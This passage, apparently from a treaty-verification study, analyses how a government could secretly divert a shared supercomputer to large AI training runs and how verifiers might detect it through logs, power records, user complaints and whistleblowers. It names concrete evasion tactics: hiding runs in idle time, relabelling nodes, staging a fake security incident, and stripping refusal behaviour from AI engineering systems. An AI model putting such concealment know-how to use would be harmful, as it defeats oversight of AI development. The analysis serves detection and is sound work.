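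Publication is also voluntary. No public rule seems to require job-level data from American or European centres, so a government that planned a diversion could tell the centre to stop releasing them. A halt would be suspicious at Argonne, where new files have been appearing regularly, but it wouldn't prove anything. Snyder and colleagues note that older collections of storage logs were snapshots that their makers rarely updated. *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (Romero-Ugalde, Faqir-Rhazoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that most datasets in an older collection of job logs were outdated or no longer available. The end of a nightly automatic release would be more informative than the end of a dataset that a researcher had to prepare by hand.

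### Records that should agree with the log

Because the centre writes its own log, a verifier must check it against other records before accepting it. Some of these come from other equipment at the centre, and others are held by people outside it.

| Record | Who has it | What it can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Users' job histories | Researchers and their institutions | That listed jobs ran, with the stated size and times |
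| Electricity use | The centre and its power supplier | How hard the whole machine was working |
| Power and activity of each node | The centre | Whether nodes listed as idle or broken were busy |
| Storage activity | The centre | Whether programs were reading and writing data at the stated times |
| Network transfers | The centre and the institutions it exchanges data with | When large amounts of data moved in or out |

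Users' own job records are the hardest for a government to control. Researchers can usually list their past jobs, and many have output files and emails with dates and job numbers. Argonne's public files include the same job numbers, so a researcher in another country could check whether the public entry for one of their own jobs is correct.

A verifier could check a random sample of jobs instead of all of them. Suppose 5% of the node-hours in a log were false, and the verifier picked 60 jobs at random, with each job's chance of being picked proportional to its node-hours. The probability of picking at least one false entry would be 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%. For this to work, the verifier has to choose the jobs, reach the people who ran them and recognise a false answer. If all the users in the sample work for the government, their confirmation is much weaker evidence.

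Electricity use can help reveal jobs missing from the log, because busy accelerators draw far more power than idle ones. For example, a machine might draw 8 megawatts when idle and 24 when full. If its log shows jobs on only a fifth of the nodes, it should draw about 11 megawatts (8 + 0.2 × 16), so a meter reading of 24 would contradict the log. But a high reading would not expose a secret run logged as a simulation, because the log would already show those nodes as busy.

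Oak Ridge researchers have already released data of this kind. *Frontier HPC & Facility Data* (Sun, 2024) provides measurements of the centre's waste heat to help engineers reuse it, and *Energy dataset of Frontier supercomputer for waste heat recovery* describes this work. For Frontier's predecessor, *Long Term Per-Component Power and Thermal Measurements of the OLCF Summit System* provides average power and temperature readings for individual chips at 10-second and one-minute intervals. Neither dataset seems to be a continuing public feed. Oak Ridge's electricity supplier has another record, but that supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also belongs to the federal government.

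A verifier should check how a centre obtained its energy figures. One column in the Eagle data estimates processor energy from the chips' rated power and the time that jobs spent on them. That time comes from the job log, so the estimate will agree with the log even if the log is wrong. The same dataset has separate measurements from sensors in the nodes, and Clark published power readings from every Eagle node at one-minute intervals. Those readings don't depend on the scheduler having recorded a job, so they could reveal a node that was drawing a lot of power while the log showed no job on it.

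*The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) describes an even wider set of records from a research cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A system separate from the scheduler recorded each node's load, memory use, number of user processes and storage traffic every five minutes. It also measured the power and temperature of the cluster's building. The team intended the data partly to help a centre detect policy violations by its users, not to help a foreign state monitor the centre.

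Storage and network records add detail that power readings lack. A large training run reads huge amounts of text and regularly saves copies of the model, so nodes that the job log lists as broken shouldn't produce that traffic. Snyder and colleagues have already matched storage logs with the scheduler's data on Polaris to find out how many jobs the storage logs covered. Argonne has also published hourly records of data transfers by project and by user, with the names hidden. The institution at the other end of a transfer may have its own record.

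The centre controls most of these records, so they are most useful to a verifier who collects copies before any suspicion arises. An agreement could require each centre to send its job log, outage list and meter readings abroad every day, even in encrypted form. The centre couldn't change the copies it had already sent, and inspectors could later ask for the key and compare all the records for the same hour.

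## Would users, staff and funders notice, and would they tell anyone?

Most records of a supercomputer's work stay inside the centre, so a foreign verifier's first hint of a diversion might be a user's complaint. Many people could make such a complaint. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) lists 2,072 users and 639 projects in 2024 at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs Frontier. In fiscal year 2024, 2,013 people logged in to machines at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), according to ALCF's *2024 Operational Assessment Report*.

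### Users

These totals overstate how many people would be alarmed. The Oak Ridge figure includes people who used only its quantum computers or Summit, an older machine retired that November. OLCF's survey of people who had logged in under its main programmes between January and September 2024 went to 1,637 people. At Argonne, 1,448 of the 1,852 people in the survey had discretionary time, which ALCF doesn't guarantee and gives lower priority in the queue. Someone testing software on a small discretionary award expects to wait. The other 404 belonged to INCITE or ALCC projects, which have a stronger claim to computing time.

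An INCITE or ALCC team running jobs would notice the loss within days. Argonne's project website, MyALCF, shows how much of its allocation a team has used, how many jobs it has run recently and whether it is on course to use its whole award. It also estimates how many days of computing the team still needs. Oak Ridge has a similar site. If four-fifths of Frontier disappeared from ordinary use, many teams would soon need more days of computing than remained in their award.

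But teams often fall behind for ordinary reasons. Of the 17 INCITE projects with time on Polaris in 2024, six used at least 85% of their allocation, ten used between 32% and 73%, and one used 18%. ALCC teams did worse, with four of the twelve on Polaris using less than 6% in the year to June 2024. ALCF's explanations include competing work on other computers, software that wasn't ready and changes in priorities. A team that has barely started won't notice the loss of nodes it wasn't using. Frontier's users would be harder to placate, because INCITE projects there used 43.4 million node-hours from their 2024 awards, more than the 38.8 million the programme had promised them.

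There seems to be no documented case of a national machine losing most of its nodes for three months without a public reason, so any account of how users would react is partly guesswork. Their responses to smaller problems give some idea. After users gave feedback about Frontier's queue, OLCF created a section where jobs on up to 64 nodes could run for 24 hours. At Argonne, one ALCC team's award was too small to be useful, and by the time the team received more hours, its leader had moved on to other work. Researchers with access to another computer may leave rather than complain, which would help a government keep the training secret.

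Those who stayed would probably write to the help desk. OLCF handled 3,562 support tickets in 2024, or about 137 every two weeks. If half of the 639 projects sent one message each in the first two weeks of a diversion, the help desk would get about 320 extra tickets, more than tripling its workload.

Users could also compare experiences. OLCF holds monthly conference calls, which drew 94 people in October 2024 and 65 in December, and a 90-day run would span about three of them. There is also a user group with its own executive board, and an annual meeting, which Frontier's users held for the 22nd time in June 2026, at Oak Ridge (OLCF, 2026). A government could time its run to avoid the annual meeting, but it would be hard to stop researchers on a call from asking why nobody's jobs were starting.

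Both centres can count an interruption as scheduled only if they warn users at least 72 hours before regular maintenance or 24 hours before an emergency repair. ALCF lists only four significant outages on Polaris in 2024 and gives the cause of each. The longest, for a software upgrade in April, lasted up to three days. A 90-day loss would be about thirty times as long.

### Staff

Neither assessment gives the number of people who work at its centre. Fifty people wrote the Oak Ridge assessment, and they are presumably only part of the centre's staff. The whole laboratory employs more than 7,400 people (ORNL, 2026), but most of them have nothing to do with Frontier. A contractor, UT-Battelle, manages the laboratory for the Department of Energy, so a government planning a diversion would need help from the contractor's employees as well as its own officials.

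The best public description of what staff can see is *Harvesting, Processing, Storing data from HPCM systems* (Lenard, Pershey and colleagues, 2025), which explains how Argonne collects monitoring data from its machines. Management software on each machine produces a stream of measurements and logs. A small program on every node adds the scheduler's logs and records from XALT, a tool that lists the software libraries each program uses. Five central servers then copy these streams so several teams can read them without slowing the machine.

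One team uses the copies to prepare usage reports and track Aurora's power consumption. To find out why a job failed, engineers use a system that matches jobs with the nodes they ran on and any faults there. On average, a log entry reaches this system's searchable table about five minutes after a node writes it, and a separate table of every job updates hourly. Staff could therefore discover a very large job on its first day, even if they had no role in starting it.

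The XALT records could also help analysts learn a job's purpose. If a job submitted under a fluid dynamics project loaded libraries for training language models, an analyst could see the mismatch. This wouldn't prove anything, because researchers in many fields now train neural networks, but it would give the analyst a reason to look further.

Managers could try to keep the evidence from most employees. Argonne's central system lets administrators control access to each stream separately. They could block a team from seeing the secret job's logs, but analysts would find that their totals no longer matched the machine's power use or users' complaints. The table below gives inferences about what different employees would learn if the centre took no special steps to hide the run.

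| Staff | What they would notice | What they could learn about the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler and system administrators | One project holding most nodes for weeks | The project's name, its users and the programs it starts |
| Usage analysts | A jump in one project's hours | Which software libraries the jobs load |
| Storage engineers | Huge files that appear at regular intervals | Whether the files look like saved copies of a model |
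| User support | A rush of complaints about the queue | Only what managers tell them |
| Scientific liaisons | Their projects falling behind | Only what managers tell them |
| Power and cooling engineers | A machine at full load, as usual | Very little |

When an INCITE or ALCC team at Argonne uses too little of its allocated time, staff contact the team to find out why and try to help. During a diversion, the liaisons would be asking researchers about a delay that the centre itself had caused. Managers would have to tell the liaisons about the diversion or deceive them too.

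### Funders

The Department of Energy's centres report to it often. OLCF has a weekly call with the department's local office and with ASCR, which pays for the machines. It also sends monthly and quarterly reports and has a detailed budget review each year. Unless ASCR's staff were part of the plan, the centre would have to start misleading them within a week.

Each centre also writes a yearly operational assessment, in which it answers the department's standard questions about user support, reliability, allocation, security and other matters. The assessments have fixed definitions, which make one year comparable with the next:

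| Measure | Definition | Polaris, 2024 | Frontier, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall availability | Share of the year when users could use the machine | 97.7% | 98.5% |
| Scheduled availability | The same, leaving out planned maintenance | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Utilisation | Share of available node-hours that jobs used | 94.7% | 86.7% |
| Mean time to interrupt | Average time between outages of any kind | 30 days | 28 days |
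| Mean time to failure | Average time between unplanned outages | 122 days | 91 days |
| Large-job share for INCITE | Share of its node-hours from jobs on at least a fifth of the nodes | 61% | 56% |

The department wants these machines to run large jobs. Its 2024 target for Frontier was for at least 35% of node-hours to come from jobs using a fifth or more of the nodes, and the actual figure was 58%. A training run on 2,048 nodes would count toward this target, so its size alone wouldn't look strange.

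Polaris had little spare time in 2024. It delivered 4,196,561 node-hours at 94.7% utilisation, so about 235,000 went unused, enough to keep 27 nodes busy all year. Taking 80% of its 560 nodes for 90 days would require about 968,000 node-hours, four times the unused amount. That is about as much as all discretionary projects used in the whole year (966,000). INCITE projects used about 2,556,000 node-hours and ALCC projects about 602,000.

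Frontier had more idle time. Its jobs used 72.5 million of 83.6 million available node-hours, leaving 11.2 million unused. That averages about 2.7 million per 90 days, a sixth of what a run on 80% of the original nodes would need. Much of this time would be hard to use, because the scheduler sometimes has to keep nodes empty while it gathers enough for a large job.

But a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty, needs only about 600,000 node-hours, or 5% of Frontier's idle time in 2024. Training software can stop and resume, so a patient government might fit such a run into idle periods. Other users would lose nothing, and the centre's utilisation would rise by less than one percentage point.

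The centre's staff and equipment suppliers also use the machine. The three allocation programmes account for 69.0 million of the 72.5 million node-hours, and staff and suppliers appear to have used most of the rest. At 30% training efficiency, those 3.5 million node-hours would be enough for about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The assessment doesn't divide this time among projects, so a training run a few times over the draft treaty's limit could fit inside it without changing the published totals much.

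A run on most of the machine would be much harder to fit in. Suppose a government had taken 7,520 of Frontier's nodes for 90 days in 2024, and that the remaining nodes stayed as busy as usual. The run would distort a different figure depending on how the centre recorded it:

| How the centre records the run | Figure that changes | Actual, 2024 | With the run (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As idle nodes | Utilisation | 87% | 70% |
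| As nodes out of service | Overall availability, counted by node | 98.5% | 79% |
| As a discretionary project | Discretionary share of the three programmes' time | 10% | 30% |
| As staff or vendor work | Node-hours outside the three programmes | 3.5 million | 19 million |

Some of these results would be easier to explain than others. ALCF considers utilisation of 80% or more acceptable for a machine of this kind, but Summit ran at only 73% in its final year and Polaris at 81% in 2023. A fall in utilisation to 70% would therefore raise questions but still be plausible. Overall availability of 79% would miss the department's target for Frontier, which was 85% in 2024 and rises to 90% for later years.

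The centre could also protect INCITE's annual total, so an official who checked only whether INCITE had met its target would miss the diversion. Even with the run, other work on Frontier would still have received about 58 million node-hours over the year. If the centre gave INCITE priority in the other nine months, it could deliver the 38.8 million it had promised. Everyone else would then get about a third less than they received in 2024. OLCF already adjusts its rules when INCITE falls behind. In October 2024 it relaxed the usual penalties for INCITE teams that had overrun their awards, so that the programme as a whole would get its allotted time.

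The Oak Ridge assessment plots Frontier's hours by programme and month, so an official who looked at the charts would probably notice a three-month collapse. But OLCF dated its 2024 assessment April 2025, long after a run early in 2024 would have finished. By early December 2026, neither centre seems to have published its assessment for 2025. The weekly and quarterly reports arrive much sooner, but they go to the same government that would be ordering the diversion.

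### From noticing to telling

An agreement could make it easier for people who notice a diversion to report it. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this, which they call personnel-based verification: whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work. All three rely on the fact that it is hard for a large group of people to keep a secret. They need no new hardware, so states could start using them sooner than most technical monitoring.

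Baker and colleagues worry that encrypted messages might not be safe enough for employees who choose to report a violation, because a government could watch them on camera or tamper with their computers. They suggest that employees instead make regular visits to a nearby building that the verifier controls. The government would have to send many relevant employees, and each visit would last equally long, so nobody could identify a whistleblower by the time spent inside.

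During the visit, an employee could check what the government had declared about their own work. A scheduler administrator might read that a fluid dynamics project had used 7,000 nodes in March and remember that the project was much smaller. This could expose a false declaration even if the administrator knew nothing about AI training. To protect other secrets, both sides would agree beforehand on what employees could discuss.

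Baker and colleagues also suggest rewards, such as money or asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. Its rewards are 10% to 30% of the fines a tip helps bring in. A treaty body would have no comparable fines to share, so governments would have to pay into a fund. Rewards can attract false reports, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when other evidence confirmed the claim.

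Interviews can help reveal secret training even if nobody wants to report it, because the verifier can ask several people about the same events and look for answers that don't match. At a supercomputing centre, an interviewer could ask a storage engineer which project had written the most data in March, ask a liaison which teams had complained, and compare both answers with the job log. People who agreed on a false story would have to keep it consistent across many ordinary details.

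Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages or break into computers without the target government's permission. States with weak intelligence services could partly rely on stronger ones, since the United States and China would have their own reasons to check on each other. But other countries would find it hard to test an accusation based on secret evidence.

A centre is small enough to make this approach practical. If 50 employees each spent an hour with the verifier every three months, the visits would take 200 hours a year. It would be harder to make sure that the government sent the right people. Baker and colleagues suggest checking names against publications and social media, and testing whether visitors know what their supposed job requires. At Oak Ridge, the verifier could start with the author list of the annual assessment.

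A government could choose a small group of loyal people, watch them closely and tell each only what they needed to know. Baker and colleagues are most doubtful about this case, and don't know whether rewards and protection for whistleblowers would overcome a serious effort of this kind. Large AI projects have usually involved many people, such as the 287 contributors that OpenAI credited for GPT-4. But a government that used published methods on an existing machine could manage with far fewer, and the centre's administrators might believe they were supporting an approved defence project.

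Automation could shrink the group further. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected AI to take over some of the engineering work, and it has since taken over much of the programming at the leading companies. They suggest governments could require AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden work and try to report it, but a government could remove that behaviour from its own systems. People would still have to give the orders, maintain the machine and deal with the researchers who had lost their computing time.

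### How long do secrets last?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a simple mathematical model of secret-keeping. It assumes that N people know a secret and that each has the same small probability p of revealing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. One leak is enough to expose it. The probability that the secret is out after t years is:

L = 1 − e<sup>−φt</sup>, where φ = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

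Grimes estimated p from three American scandals, assuming that the probability of exposure had reached 50% by the time each secret came out:

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a programme of internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
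| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Applying the lowest and highest values to a diversion gives these probabilities of exposure:

| People who know | Within 90 days, lowest p | Within 90 days, highest p | Within 5 years, lowest p | Within 5 years, highest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.05% | 3% | 1% | 44% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 9% | 4% | 86% |

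According to this model, 50 people would almost certainly keep a 90-day run secret. Even at the highest value of p, 2,000 people would have about a 91% chance of finishing before anyone exposed the run. A leak would be more likely to come years later, when the government already had its AI model.

There are good reasons to distrust these numbers. The original formula was wrong when the number of people changed over time. In one of Grimes's examples, the probability that a secret had come out rose and then fell as the people who knew it died, although a secret that is out can't become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this by adding up the risk over time, and a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses the corrected form. The mistake doesn't affect the table above, which assumes a constant number of people.

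Another flaw in the formula is that φ can never be greater than 1, which matters most for short secrets. Under the formula, a 90-day secret would have a 78% chance of lasting even if a billion people knew it. The effect is small for the group sizes in the table. Letting the risk grow in proportion to the number of people would raise the 9% to about 11% and the 86% to about 91%.

The estimates of p are a more serious problem. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one critic called the input values "completely unsupportable" and said that removing the faulty equations left a standard probability curve. Another pointed out that statisticians had published better methods in 1972 for handling risks that change over time.

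The PRISM estimate depends heavily on how many people are assumed to have known the secret. Grimes counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency, while acknowledging that far fewer people probably knew. If only 300 did, p would be a hundred times higher. The sample also consists of three secrets that eventually came out. It can't include secrets that governments have kept, which would lower p. The first error makes the estimate of p too low and the second makes it too high, and nobody knows which is larger.

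The FBI case also shows how long a warning can stay inside an organisation. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the scandal, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. An administrator at a supercomputing centre who found a suspicious job would probably also tell a manager first, and the training run would be over if the manager took three months to reply.

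Grimes considered only leaks by people who know the secret, which is the biggest omission for a shared machine. Most of a supercomputer's users wouldn't know about the training run and wouldn't have agreed to keep it secret. A researcher who complained on a monthly call that Frontier had been unusable since January wouldn't feel like a whistleblower, because they would be talking about their own work. Such complaints should be far more common than leaks, though each would give a verifier much less information.

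### Foreign users and cleared staff

Some of Frontier's most prominent users work abroad. Two teams won Gordon Bell prizes, the best-known awards in supercomputing, for work on Frontier in 2024. One team was from the University of Melbourne and the other was from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. If their computing jobs had stopped for three months, officials in Australia or Saudi Arabia could have asked them about it without permission from the US government.

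INCITE publishes the names of its projects' leaders and their institutions, so a verifier could contact 20 foreign team members every month and ask how many node-hours they had used and how long their jobs had waited. If most of them reported that their usage had collapsed in the same week, the verifier could ask the American government for an explanation. The researchers wouldn't have to accuse anyone or reveal scientific secrets, but some might still refuse to answer for fear of losing access to the machine.

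The government could exclude foreign users before starting a secret training run. Argonne already sends information about foreign users to its security team automatically, so they would be easy to identify. But removing them all at once would interrupt dozens of projects and attract attention in several countries. A verifier that normally heard from these researchers every month should treat their sudden exclusion as a reason to investigate.

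Staff with security clearances may face prison for disclosing secrets, and they are trained not to ask about projects outside their own work. If most of a machine went to a project with no public description, they might assume somebody senior had approved it for a good reason. They might also agree with the government's decision to break the treaty, especially if they believed the other side was cheating too.

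On a machine where every user and administrator holds a clearance, as at a nuclear weapons laboratory, hundreds of people could notice missing computing time and none of them be free to tell a foreign verifier. At an open centre like Oak Ridge, foreign researchers could report the missing time within weeks, but the employees who could explain where it went would still depend on the government for their jobs.

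## Has work been hidden on shared supercomputers before?

People have hidden work on shared supercomputers in two ways. Employees, users and hackers have run programs, often to mine cryptocurrency, that the centre stopped as soon as it found them. Governments have also allowed military research on machines with thousands of civilian users without telling the public what the research was. Neither closely resembles a secret training run, and nobody seems to have documented a case in which hidden work filled most of a national machine for months.

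### Mining by users and employees

Cryptocurrency miners earn digital coins by having computers do enormous numbers of calculations. Those who mine on a supercomputer pay for neither the hardware nor the electricity. Like a secret training run, mining needs a lot of computing time and produces no scientific results.

The clearest official account is in the March 2014 report to Congress by the National Science Foundation's inspector general, which describes a researcher who mined bitcoin on supercomputers at two universities. He used more than $150,000 of computing time funded by the foundation and earned bitcoin worth between $8,000 and $10,000. He said he had been testing the computers, but neither university had authorised any tests. He worked remotely and may have tried to hide his activity, including by reaching one of the machines through a mirror site in Europe. The foundation ended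 his access to every supercomputer it funds. The inspector general had received reports about the mining but didn't publish who first noticed it or how long it had lasted.

This theft was tiny compared with diverting most of a supercomputer to secret AI training. Frontier cost about $600 million, or roughly $1.50 per node-hour over five years, excluding electricity and staff. At that rate, a 90-day run on 80% of Frontier (16.2 million node-hours) would use about $24 million of computing time, around 160 times what the researcher took.

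Harvard had a similar case in February 2014, when the assistant dean for research computing told the university's computer users by email that someone had been mining dogecoin, another digital currency, on the Odyssey cluster. The email, quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for 'Dogecoin' Mining Operation*, said the mining had consumed "significant resources". Odyssey had 14,000 processor cores, according to insideHPC's *Harvard Supercomputer Highjacked to Mine Cryptocurrency* (2014), but Harvard didn't reveal how many the miner had used. The miner permanently lost access to the university's research computers.

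The Harvard mining probably lasted days rather than months. A researcher who invested in dogecoin told The Harvard Crimson that many days of mining that week might have earned hundreds or perhaps thousands of dollars. Officials declined to explain how they discovered the mining.

The Russian Federal Nuclear Center is a secret nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, a closed city about 400 kilometres east of Moscow. In February 2018 the centre confirmed the arrest of two employees for mining cryptocurrency on its supercomputer, according to the Russian news agencies cited in Fox Business' *Russian nuke researchers arrested for illicit crypto-mining*. A spokeswoman said the centre had stopped them "in time". IBTimes UK's *Russian nuclear engineers arrested for using one of country's largest supercomputers* mentions several engineers and gives the machine's speed as one petaflop, about a two-thousandth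 of Frontier's peak.

The Sarov machine wasn't supposed to be connected to the internet. According to ForkLog's *Nuclear Scientists Arrested in Russia for 'Bitcoin Mining Plot'*, the engineers' attempt to connect it alerted the security department. If so, they may have mined very little. Scroll.in's *Russia*, which relies on a BBC report, says it was unclear when the attempt took place.

Miners are easier to catch than many other intruders because their software keeps contacting servers outside the centre. *Crypto-Hotwire* (2021) describes illegal mining on a university's computers in early 2018, which probably set off about seven security notifications a day. In one part of the university, frequent visits to mining websites led security staff to the computers involved. The researchers believe a miner who kept network traffic to a minimum would have been much harder to find.

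Staff could copy the training text onto the machine before a secret training run, and the software could then work for weeks without contacting the internet. Watching for internet connections, which apparently exposed the miners at Sarov, would therefore be of little use. But the run's size would make it much harder to hide from other users than the mining was.

### The European break-ins of 2020

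In May 2020, hackers broke into supercomputers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, and at least a dozen organisations had to disable their systems, according to Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks*. The hackers used stolen login details to move from one centre to the next. The affected machines included ARCHER in Edinburgh, which was Britain's national supercomputer before ARCHER2, and five clusters in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* also lists three machines at the Jülich centre.

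Some of the hackers may have had access for longer than a 90-day training run would take. The operators of NEMO, a cluster in Freiburg, thought the attacks might have begun on January 9, 2020, about four months before the shutdowns, according to DefenseMirror's *Supercomputers in Research Institutes across Germany, UK Hacked* (2020). The director of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich also dated the first break-ins to early that year, according to LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020).

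None of these centres seems to have published how much computing time the hackers used. The hackers may have used so little that no scientist waited longer for a job. The four months at Freiburg are therefore evidence that intruders can stay hidden, but not that anyone can secretly occupy thousands of nodes.

Staff at the centres made the discoveries, and the news reached some centres indirectly. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, gives a detailed timeline from the University of Bath, where he led the response. Jülich told the German office of Cray, a supercomputer manufacturer. That office told Cray's British office, which warned ARCHER. Bath's computing manager passed on an email about ARCHER late on May 11, but its vague subject line didn't convey the urgency.

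Bath had its own machine, Balena, with about 400 users. On the evening of May 12, its administrator saw no sign that hackers had gained full control. The next morning, the team discovered that a filter was treating its emails about the incident as spam. By that afternoon, the administrator believed hackers had compromised the machine, which had apparently been under attack since May 3. Even an expert who had been warned and was looking for hackers needed most of a day to find convincing evidence.

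Davenport complains about poor communication between countries, but the route through Cray suggests that suppliers could be a useful source for a verifier. A supplier's engineers may work with several centres and hear about unusual events at all of them. If a government explained a diversion as a three-month hardware fault, the supplier would know whether anyone had asked for spare parts. A foreign supplier would be most useful, since a domestic one could face the same pressure as the centre to stay quiet.

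The hackers also had a tool that the investigators thought was for altering log files. Nobody has said that they changed the scheduler's job log, but they evidently expected to be able to falsify some of a supercomputer's records. A centre's own administrators already have the access needed to do this.

### An unexplained motive

Investigators still disagree about what the hackers wanted. The security team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), which links research computers across Europe, warned at the time that a group was attacking academic data centres to mine cryptocurrency. The British security company Cado identified software for mining the cryptocurrency Monero. EGI (2020) later said that mining software had affected some of the sites, but that there was no evidence of attacks on its own members' data centres.

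The University of Edinburgh denied that the ARCHER incident was related to mining, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). The LRZ's director called mining an unproven hypothesis. Davenport suspects that mining may have been camouflage for something else, and said in June 2026 that researchers without access to classified information still didn't know how the hack had worked.

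The break-ins matter for a treaty because they show that noticing an event is much easier than explaining it. Police and national cybersecurity agencies investigated with the centres' cooperation, and many people strongly wanted an answer, but six years later there was still no agreed public account of the purpose. A foreign verifier who learned that something odd had happened on a supercomputer would have less access than those investigators, and the centre might want to mislead the verifier.

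A government could also use a similar shutdown as a cover story, by staging a security incident, locking everyone out and starting its own jobs. Some machines kept computing during the real shutdowns while their users were locked out. SecurityWeek reported that jobs already running or waiting on ARCHER would continue even though nobody could log in. The LRZ's main machine was still running jobs on June 1, more than two weeks after the centre had cut off outside access. The centre planned to let users in only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. when it reopened.

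A government would struggle to make such a closure last 90 days. According to the university's statement in Paul's *Supercomputers Across Europe Targeted in Crypto-mining Attack*, ARCHER was due back on May 22, after 11 days. The Swiss national centre, CSCS, found malicious activity on its own systems and closed them to outside users (CSCS, 2020). It later announced that it had shut down on May 14 and was open again by May 27. Users' queued jobs would also run out long before three months were up. A serious hack also attracts the police, other centres and the press, whose attention a government with a secret on the machine would most want to avoid.

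The cases so far differ widely in size and in how much the centres disclosed:

| Case | Known scale | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF-funded researcher, 2014 | More than $150,000 of computing time at two universities | Not published | Reports to the inspector general |
| Harvard, 2014 | A "significant" part of a 14,000-core cluster | Probably days | Staff told users by email, but didn't explain how they knew |
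| Sarov, 2018 | A one-petaflop machine, share unknown | Not published | The engineers reportedly tried to connect it to the internet |
| European break-ins, 2020 | At least a dozen organisations, computing time unknown | Up to four months on one cluster | Staff found intruders and warned other centres |

In all four cases, the centre or its funder wanted the activity to stop. Harvard's managers banned the miner and told everyone why. If the managers had approved the job, a technician who found it would have learned that it was authorised and probably taken no further action. The LRZ's director said that his staff would notice a sudden rise in power use at once, but that protects an agreement only if someone tells a verifier.

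### Military work at Chinese centres

The best-known examples of work that a government seems to have allowed but not publicised come from China, whose national supercomputing centres also serve many civilian customers. Much of the official evidence comes from the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

In February 2015 the US Department of Commerce added the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List, along with the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), they were added because the university had used American chips and circuit boards to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers at the three centres, and the US government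 believed these machines were used in "nuclear explosive activities".

Four years later, the department reported that the university had kept buying restricted goods under another name and from four addresses that weren't on the list (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry*, 2019). This deception was aimed at foreign suppliers and export officials, though, and there is no sign that the university also hid its work from the centres' other users.

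The 2019 notice also reports that Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer manufacturer, had publicly acknowledged a range of military customers and uses. This is stronger evidence of military work than an anonymous American assessment, because it came from the company itself. But those customers may have had their own machines, so the acknowledgment doesn't prove that military and civilian users shared one.

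In April 2021 the department listed four more national centres, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, along with three chip organisations. That brought the number of listed centres to seven, more than half of China's national centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives the same reason for every new entry: it supported China's military, its military modernisation "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The wording does not specify which centre did which kind of work. It could describe a centre that ran a few calculations for a naval engineer or one that regularly simulated nuclear explosions.

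Officials from several American departments decide on these listings by majority vote. They need "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation is acting against American interests, a much lower standard than proof in court. The notices give the officials' conclusions but not the intelligence behind them. China's foreign ministry condemned the 2021 listings as an attempt to suppress Chinese technology and promised to protect the organisations' rights.

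Even if every American claim is correct, the notices don't include how many nodes the military projects used or for how long. This is the most important missing fact for judging whether a diversion could work. Other users of Tianhe-2 would have had no reason to care what a weapons designer was calculating on 2% of the machine, but a project that took up 80% would have affected nearly all of them.

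### The alleged theft from Tianjin

On February 4, 2026, a seller on a criminal forum offered data allegedly stolen from China's National Supercomputing Center. Two days later an account called FlamingChina posted samples, according to Fliegerfaust, an aerospace website. In April, Yee reported for CNN in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* that experts believed the data came from the Tianjin centre, which has more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies. The hacker claimed to have more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) of data, including secret defence documents and missile designs.

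The theft remains unverified, as Tom's Hardware's *10 petabytes of sensitive data stolen from China's National Supercomputing Center* described it, and the experts who looked at the samples couldn't trace the origin of every file. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, lists radar test results and simulations of weapons effects among the samples, with some documents marked as classified for up to ten years. It also cites a researcher known as NetAskari, who says that Chinese military contractors widely use the centre for virtual testing. The sourcing for that claim is weak, but the claim is plausible and fits the American listing of 2015.

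If the samples are real, secret military projects have shared a centre with thousands of other clients, and the public learned the details only because of a hacker. Sharing evidently doesn't stop a government from keeping a project's content secret. But most of the 6,000 listed clients probably used only a small part of the centre, and none of the reports describes a military project that displaced other clients' work.

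The size of the alleged theft is relevant to how well centres monitor data transfers. Experts quoted in *The alleged breach of China's National Supercomputing Center* (Paganini, 2026) thought that the hacker had removed the data quietly over a long period. Removing it over six months would have required an average rate of about 5 gigabits a second. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take up only 2 terabytes, or a five-thousandth of the alleged total. The LRZ's director was confident that his centre would immediately notice a large unannounced transfer. Either Tianjin's monitoring was much worse than the LRZ's, or the hacker exaggerated, or centres in general are too confident about what they would notice.

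### Secret work in the United States and Europe

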